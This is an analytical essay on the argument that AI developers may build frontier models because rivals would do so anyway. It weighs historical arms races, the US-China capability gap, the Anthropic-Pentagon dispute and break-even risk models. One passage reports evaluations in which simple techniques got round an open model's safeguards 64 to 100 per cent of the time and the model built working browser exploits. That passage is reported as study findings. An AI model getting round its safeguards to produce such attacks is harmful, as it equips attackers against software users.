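A rival needs both intent and means, so the probabilities multiply. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival wants to build something, and a 40 per cent chance that it could do so within five years if it tried, the chance that it will do so in that time is 20 per cent. An official who reports only what the rival could do would give a figure of 40 per cent, twice the actual chance.

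A rival may also give up, so a forecast that was reasonable in 1941 can be wrong by 1944.

### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms can split. Physicists elsewhere soon realised this might make a bomb possible. They had good reason to fear Germany would build one, because it had excellent physicists, a large chemical industry and control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on a bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one.

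The fear was reasonable, but the German programme stayed small. By mid-1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Their scientists continued some research, mainly on a reactor, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American project, by contrast, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

The Allies confirmed this in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found a leading German physicist's papers, which showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan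 in August.

Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he says he asked to go home late that year, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He left on Christmas Eve, and is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. The reasons he gives for his colleagues staying did not depend on Germany. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

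Supporters of the project could fairly say that Germany was not the only possible rival. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from stolen American designs. But a forecast that the Soviet Union would follow four years later was not what had persuaded Rotblat to start. One way to find out how much a builder relies on the claim that others will do it is to ask beforehand what they would do if they learned that the rival had stopped.

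### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials knew who their rival was and that it could build the missile, but they still needed to find out how many it was building.

In early 1960, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential election. The Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for American missiles, generally gave higher figures than the Army and Navy.

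Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960, American satellites began returning film that covered far more of it. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number of operational launchers at about four, which means the 1960 forecast was roughly forty times too high.

The analysts were right that the Soviet Union had a long-range missile, but wrong to assume that it would build its first model in large numbers. They assumed this because it was the outcome they feared most. The missile was enormous, took hours to prepare and stood on an exposed launch pad, so Soviet planners built very few and waited for a better one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made this mistake easier to make by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

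The correction did little to slow the American programme. Kennedy had already speeded it up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main land-based type. By about 1970, nearly a decade later than forecast, the Soviet Union did have more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, but the American build-up may itself have encouraged the Soviet one.

### The hydrogen bomb

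The argument held up better in the case of the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether the country should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members at the meeting advised against it.

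Six of the committee's members wrote that the weapon should never be produced, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. They accepted that the Russians might succeed in building one, but argued that an American effort would not deter them. They also argued that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to proceed.

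President Harry Truman decided otherwise on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of a few minutes. He is said to have asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, he answered that the United States had no choice.

Truman asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb, but records that became available decades later support his view of their intent too. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Soviet research on a hydrogen bomb from 1946, well before the American decision. Andrei Sakharov joined the work in 1948 and proposed a practical design within months. Sakharov, who later became a famous dissident and so had little reason to defend the Soviet government, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

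The delay was also short. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a small explosion sets off a much larger one, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955. The Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the design independently, as scientists working on the same problem often do.

Premise 1 was therefore true, but that didn't mean Truman had no choice. Sakharov's first design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, had an explosive force of about 400,000 tons of TNT. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500,000 tons. Herbert York, a physicist who directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, since its atomic stockpile would have protected it while it caught up. Soviet records opened after York wrote make it harder to believe that Stalin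 would have held back too, but they do little to weaken York's argument about the stockpile.

### Which rivals an AI developer has

An American frontier developer's closest rivals are other American companies. They sell their models, so they plainly intend to release competing ones, and the delay is short. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the two models tied on an index that combines many capability tests. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5.1, customers would soon have had a comparable model.

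That strongly supports premise 1 in a dispute between American companies. When the argument is about China, the rivals are Chinese companies or the Chinese government, and people disagree about what those rivals want.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path beyond it to superintelligence. Chinese developers did not join the September 2026 calls for a slower pace, and Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use trade threats to get a mutual deal.

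American officials often talk about a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a White House plan that describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and a warning by Vice President JD Vance that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. But these statements are much better evidence of American intentions than of Chinese ones.

The Chinese government's published plans emphasize using AI more than reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, including 70 per cent adoption of certain AI applications by 2027. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. Two countries with those aims would compete, but they would be pursuing different goals.

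Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race at all, because AI has no finish line and new methods spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. They are right that nobody has defined what winning would mean. But premise 1 requires only that somebody else build the next model, and competition can lead to that without a finish line, just as two shops can push each other to open on Sundays without either winning.

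Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay doesn't show whether China is trying to build superintelligence either. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers who also criticized it. Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict its access to chips, and Xiao Qian noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. A government could make these complaints about American policy whether or not it was trying to build superintelligence.

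Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. A government that believed it was close to having a decisive weapon would probably not allow that. But giving models away is a sensible way for a follower to win users from richer competitors, and a government could stop this when a model seemed important enough.

On this evidence, Chinese companies will probably keep building the most capable models they can, which is enough to predict more capable Chinese models. It is much less certain that the Chinese state is running a programme to get superintelligence first and dominate other countries with it. The self-defence version of the argument depends on something closer to such a programme. Signs that would support it include the state taking over the companies' computers, paying for a single giant project or forbidding the companies to publish their models.

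### What Chinese developers have to work with

Advanced chips are the scarcest requirement. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Following is easier than leading, however. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Distillation also helps followers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was calling for tighter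 export controls, arguing that this kind of copying was rapidly closing the gap.

Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it gains if Washington believes this. Its position is a little like the Air Force's in 1960, except that outsiders can test many of the Chinese models for themselves.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match each important open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American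 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

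The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

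A recent decision by Anthropic lets us check what such a gap means in practice. In April 2026 it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders because it expected other developers to build similar models soon. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

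The authors work for Anthropic, but other groups have also found the model capable. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though it failed against Chrome. So others did build it, and they released it with fewer precautions. But defenders used the five months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with Anthropic's model, so holding back can achieve something even if Premise 1 is true.

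### What the measurements leave out

Raschka's 93 days is the age of the score that Kimi has matched, but for this argument the lead is the time Moonshot will need to match today's best model. On Raschka's index Kimi scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Nobody can know how long that gap will take to close until it has closed. The 93-day figure also rises by a day every day until the next open-weight release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi on 4 November.

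Developers also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than the public one. It could also be narrower, because a comparison with open-weight models leaves out any better models that Chinese companies haven't released.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a test whose questions are public, even without meaning to. The comparison is older than Raschka's, so its figures are probably out of date, but public tests could still make followers look closer than they are.

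A careful estimate for late 2026 would put Chinese developers three months to a year behind American ones, depending on the ability and the test. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, August 2024) put China about a year behind on public tests. American officials had better evidence in 1961, when satellites let them count Soviet missile launchers. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe models that a company keeps on its own computers.

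### The lead as a limit on slowing down

These numbers matter because Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries.

If a leader that is *L* months ahead works at a fraction *s* of its former speed for *T* months, and the follower continues at the leader's former speed, the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *s*)*T*

A leader that works at half speed will be level with the follower after six months if its lead is three months, and after two years if its lead is 12 months. In both cases, the leader will by then have delayed its own work by the length of its original lead.

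This causes difficulty for Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but a three-month lead allows only three months. Even the cybersecurity gap would allow only six or seven. To lengthen the lead and leave more room to slow down, he also asks Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Xiang's complaint is accurate in this respect, since the plan does use restrictions on China to give the United States more time for caution.

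Widening the American lead to gain a safety margin also has risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were about to reach AGI.

The limit may also be looser than the formula implies, because followers that rely on copying would slow down somewhat too. And with a seventh of the computing capacity, Chinese developers might find it much harder to pull ahead than to catch up, though a slowdown lasting years would give them time to build more capacity.

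Finally, being overtaken matters only if it lets the other side do something harmful. Bauschard asks whether one country has a particular ability that the other can't counter. A Chinese model that ranked first for a month would be embarrassing, but a Chinese system that could break into American weapons, and that American defenders couldn't stop, would be dangerous even if an American model still ranked first. So the limit on slowing down should be tighter for abilities such as cyberattack than for general capability. Amodei's claim is a useful warning about long unilateral pauses, but it is not an objection to delays of a few weeks for testing, because even the shortest measured gap is long enough to allow them.

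### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested premise 1 more directly, because a company refused. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were running on classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

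Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic later challenged the label in court.

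Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier. The "others will" argument was right that another company would take the work. Replacing Claude was slower, and Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

It is a separate question whether others supplied the two uses that Anthropic had refused, mass domestic surveillance and AI directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it had the same objections to them. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can change that policy itself. After public criticism, Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic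 and sloppy", and OpenAI amended the contract in early March to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI also said that it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearances. Its terms were looser than Anthropic's on weapons but, after the amendment, fairly close on surveillance. The contracts do not show how the military later used any company's models. An Anthropic employee who had argued in January that "if we refuse, somebody else will supply the Pentagon" would have been right that another company would supply models, but only partly right about the terms.

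## Estimating what one developer's participation changes

Even if others will build the next model anyway, a developer that joins them changes what happens, usually by adding a competitor without removing a worse one. Premise 2 is that others building the technology would be at least as bad as us building it, and premise 3 is that us building it does no harm in other ways. To test these premises, we have to estimate how likely a disaster is with us in the race and how likely it is without us.

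### What joining a race changes

A new developer can affect the result in at least five ways.

1. It may get there first, which helps if it is more careful than whoever would otherwise have led.
2. It may make everyone go faster, because rivals with one more competitor have more reason to release early and cut their testing short.
3. It may change how careful its rivals are. They may copy its precautions or drop their own to keep up. It may also persuade lawmakers to adopt better or worse rules for everybody.
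4. It may bring in talent and money that would otherwise have gone to other fields.
5. It may teach its followers, who can read its papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs.

These effects overlap. Extra money matters mainly because it lets companies go faster, so an estimate that includes both effects in full counts the same harm twice.

### A break-even example

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without us, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If we join, there is a 30 per cent chance that we lead, and because we are careful the risk is then 10 per cent. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk is 20 per cent plus *a*, the percentage points that our entry adds by speeding rivals up. The total risk if we join, in per cent, is

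0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (20 + *a*) = 17 + 0.7*a*

Joining leaves the risk unchanged when this equals 20, which happens when *a* is about 4.3. If we add less than that, joining makes the world safer.

Suppose the example we set also makes rivals more careful and lowers their risk by *b* points. Joining then breaks even when *a* − *b* is 4.3. If *b* is 2, speeding rivals up can add 6.3 points to their risk before joining does net harm.

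The table changes one assumption of the original example at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even value of *a* |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.3 |
| Our example lowers rivals' risk by 2 points | 6.3 |
| Our chance of leading is 10 per cent | 1.1 |
| Our own risk is 15 per cent | 2.1 |
| The hurry adds *a* to our own risk too | 3.0 |
| We are no more careful than our rivals | 0 |

Founders have to be right about two flattering beliefs, that they have a good chance of leading and that they are much more careful than their competitors. A modest error in either removes most of the margin. A developer with no chance of leading can do good only through its example, and only if *b* is larger than *a*.

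The example also assumes that only the leader can cause a disaster. If a careless rival reaches the same capability a month after a careful leader, leading may have prevented very little.

### How the AI companies came to be founded

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders of all four later companies gave safety as a reason, and none of the companies already competing dropped out.

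Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence that a new entrant speeds up its rivals. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but let few outsiders use it, partly because executives feared for the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January the newspaper described Google's plans to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to shorten its reviews of possible harms. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

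OpenAI was founded to keep Google from getting AI first, but it made Google move faster and, if the reports are right, less carefully. It is much harder to estimate how much sooner the rush began because of OpenAI. Meta had put a chatbot online in August 2022, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because it feared that rivals would release a chatbot first. Without OpenAI, the rush might have begun a few months later or several years later. If each month of lost safety work added half a percentage point of risk (another invented figure), the break-even point in the example would be between eight and nine months.

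Anthropic's founding may also have done harm at OpenAI. The founders included Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. If people like her were making OpenAI more careful, it became less careful when they left, and Anthropic has to make up for that before it does any net good.

### Talent and money

A reputation for safety can also draw careful people into making AI more capable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 largely out of belief in its founding premise. Zarkesh did reinforcement learning research to improve how models use computers, then quit about three months before writing the letter, no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. This is only one case, and Zarkesh might otherwise have done similar work at another company.

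The same doubt applies to money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever. Some of those investors would otherwise have bought shares in other AI companies, so Anthropic's existence added less than $81 billion to the field, though it probably added some.

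### What followers take from leaders

Leaders help followers most obviously by publishing. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer the following year, and Anthropic and the Chinese developers later used it as well. Leaders have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

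Followers can also learn from a model's outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained a small open model from Meta on them. The project cost under $600, and in a quick comparison people liked the copy's answers about as much as the original's. But Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such copies mostly picked up the original's style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the copies did hardly better than before this training.

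Copying worked far better once models could write out long chains of reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained two versions of an open model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained by trial and error solved 47 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while the version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model solved 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a follower that could collect a rival's reasoning might gain in the same way. OpenAI had shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning, which made the full reasoning harder to collect.

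Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated China's AI progress through distillation, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported are evidence that Chinese companies valued its models' outputs. But followers can depend heavily on the leading developers as a group without depending much on any one of them. If Anthropic had never existed, the same companies could have copied OpenAI's or Google's models. One leader's departure slows followers a lot only if its model is well ahead of the others, or much better at something followers want.

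Safety research spreads in the same way, and sometimes also makes models more capable. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei published a method for training AI on people's judgments of which of two results was better. They intended it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This work led to a commercial product, ChatGPT. A developer that publishes such a method raises both *b* and *a*.

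### The race to the top

Amodei argues that Anthropic's effect on its rivals is mostly good, and calls the process a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best researchers, which pressures other companies to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI.

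The hiring mechanism is the most specific part of the case. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and it was Amodei's idea that some of them send messages to the companies they turned down. These messages can work where good researchers are scarce, because a company that keeps losing recruits for the same reason can fix the problem by adopting the practice they cite. But a company will give up only as much as the recruits are worth to it, so a rival may publish more safety tests but is unlikely to accept falling a year behind.

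Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, which gives the company they turned down a false idea of what recruits care about. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

Some public evidence also suggests that practices spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger precautions as models become more dangerous, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's policy was not the only influence. In September 2026, within weeks of Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, the White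 House published an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps across the industry. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories alongside Anthropic. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so signing it is weak evidence that a company became more careful.

A copied practice also helps only if it works, and Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them, whereas evaluators at an AI company will either rely on the industry to pay them as much as its own employees, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there.

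The companies' record is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. If Anthropic's example improves its rivals' safety, it doesn't do so for all of them. The grades also reflect the graders' views. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

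Rivals can also lead each other to loosen their restrictions. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

### Leading and following

Amodei concedes "a real tension" between leading the industry on safety and speeding the industry up, and says the Race to the Top also works when a company is behind its competitors, though less powerfully.

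Mowshowitz takes the concession further. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race on both, and he considers even the "top" in its "race to the top" on safety badly inadequate. A company doesn't need to lead if it can set an example from second place.

We can express this disagreement using the break-even example. Suppose that pushing to lead gives us a 30 per cent chance of leading, raises rivals' risk by 6 points through speed and lowers it by 2 through the example we set. The total risk is then 19.8 per cent, barely better than staying out. Suppose instead that staying slightly behind gives us only a 10 per cent chance of leading, but raises rivals' risk by 1 point and lowers it by 1. The total is then 19 per cent. With these figures, staying slightly behind does more good, but the result could reverse if leading made rivals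 more cautious than we assumed.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic once had a similar strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time, people there came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the lesser-evil argument itself contributed to this change. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

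### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

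*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The Center charges that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Even if all three charges are true, they don't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic. An unsafe company can still lower the total risk if it takes the lead from worse companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says one can be both the best available option and "insufficient to meet the moment". The signatories can't all agree on what would happen without Anthropic, since Verdon presumably doesn't object to it for speeding up AI.

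The charges do affect some terms in the estimate, however. A company that no longer promises to pause has probably raised its own risk, the 10 per cent in the example. Lobbying could matter more than anything Anthropic does with its own models, because a law binds every American developer. The evidence on Anthropic's lobbying is divided. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Mowshowitz judged a draft bill leaked from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed.

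Amodei replies to such criticism that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zarkesh has doubts about Anthropic's overall effect, but gives it a great deal of credit for delaying its next frontier training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, but expects it to have less than a month's lead to use for caution when caution matters most. If so, the 10 per cent risk in the example is too low, because even a careful leader needs time to take precautions.

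### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. If valuable technologies can go undeveloped for that long, one more well-funded developer may make AI arrive considerably sooner, and one fewer may delay it.

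That argument was stronger in 2022. Investors have since put $81 billion into one company in a day, so the technology is not neglected now. The penicillin case is a better guide to OpenAI's effect in 2015, when few organisations were trying to build general AI, than to the effect of a company that enters now.

Grace's other argument doesn't depend on how strong the economic forces are. In a simple model, two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each one's safety work also protects the other. Suppose we are one of them and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. Half of our safety work carries over to the rival. If we do only safety work, our chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero. Even if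 the AI is safe, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of using it badly, while we would always use it well.

In Grace's model, we should put everything into safety, even though this sounds like a race we should try to win. If risk falls in proportion to safety work, our work halves both 7 per cent risks, removing 3.5 percentage points from each. Letting the rival win for certain adds only about 2.5 points to the chance of bad use, so it is better for the rival to win with some safety work done than for us to win with none.

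Grace doesn't claim much for the model, and says the answer is sensitive to many numbers that could plausibly be different. The share of safety work that carries over matters most. If it were 10 per cent, our work would remove only 0.7 points from each risk, and giving up the race would do more harm than good. Anthropic's founders would also object that some safety research requires frontier models, so a developer can't choose to do only safety work. But that is a reason to have access to such models, which a company could get by working with another developer or by training models slightly behind the leader's.

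Grace also considers the objection that criticism and restraint mostly slow down the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones develop the technology first. In the example, this would lower our chance of leading without reducing the risk from our rivals. The objection is strong against restraint by a single careful company, but much weaker against a rule that slows every company equally.

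### Which terms anyone can measure

| Term | What people can measure | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Our chance of leading | Test scores, computing capacity and money | Who will lead when AI becomes most dangerous |
| How much we speed rivals up | Their release dates and review times before and after we enter | The dates if we had stayed out |
| How careful we and our rivals are | Policies, audits and reported incidents | How far precautions reduce the chance of disaster |
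| The effect of our example | Which practices rivals adopt, and when | Whether they would have adopted them anyway |
| Talent and money | Where staff came from and how much investors paid | Where both would otherwise have gone |
| What followers learn from us | Gains from copied outputs in experiments | How much they could have learned from another leader |

The answer depends on the guesses. If *a* could be anywhere from 1 to 8 in the original example, and *b* anywhere from 0 to 3, our joining might lower the risk by 4.4 points or raise it by 2.6. With ranges like these, neither a company nor its critics can say whether premise 3 is true.

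The people making the guesses also have a stake in them. Zarkesh points out that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds, which gives it a reason to stay pessimistic about them. Staff who see altruism as central to who they are have a similar reason, since they would otherwise have to consider that their work may have done harm. Some evidence on the comparison comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned over the race between them. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought both companies put winning ahead of safety. If they are that similar, Anthropic's break-even value of *a* is close to zero where OpenAI is the rival.

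Anthropic's delay of its next frontier training run could provide better evidence of its effect on other developers' speed. If OpenAI and Google then release models later than they had planned, Anthropic was probably speeding them up. If they keep to their schedules, its effect was probably small. The test would be imperfect because both companies have also endorsed a slower pace for their own reasons. Outsiders could learn more from it if all three companies gave evaluators their planned dates in advance.

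## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Premise 4 is that the builder may go ahead if somebody else would certainly do the work, their version would be at least as bad, and the builder's own part adds no further harm. This is a moral claim, so better forecasts about rivals can't settle it. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly with examples about chemists, bandits and gunmen.

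### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described George, a chemist who has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

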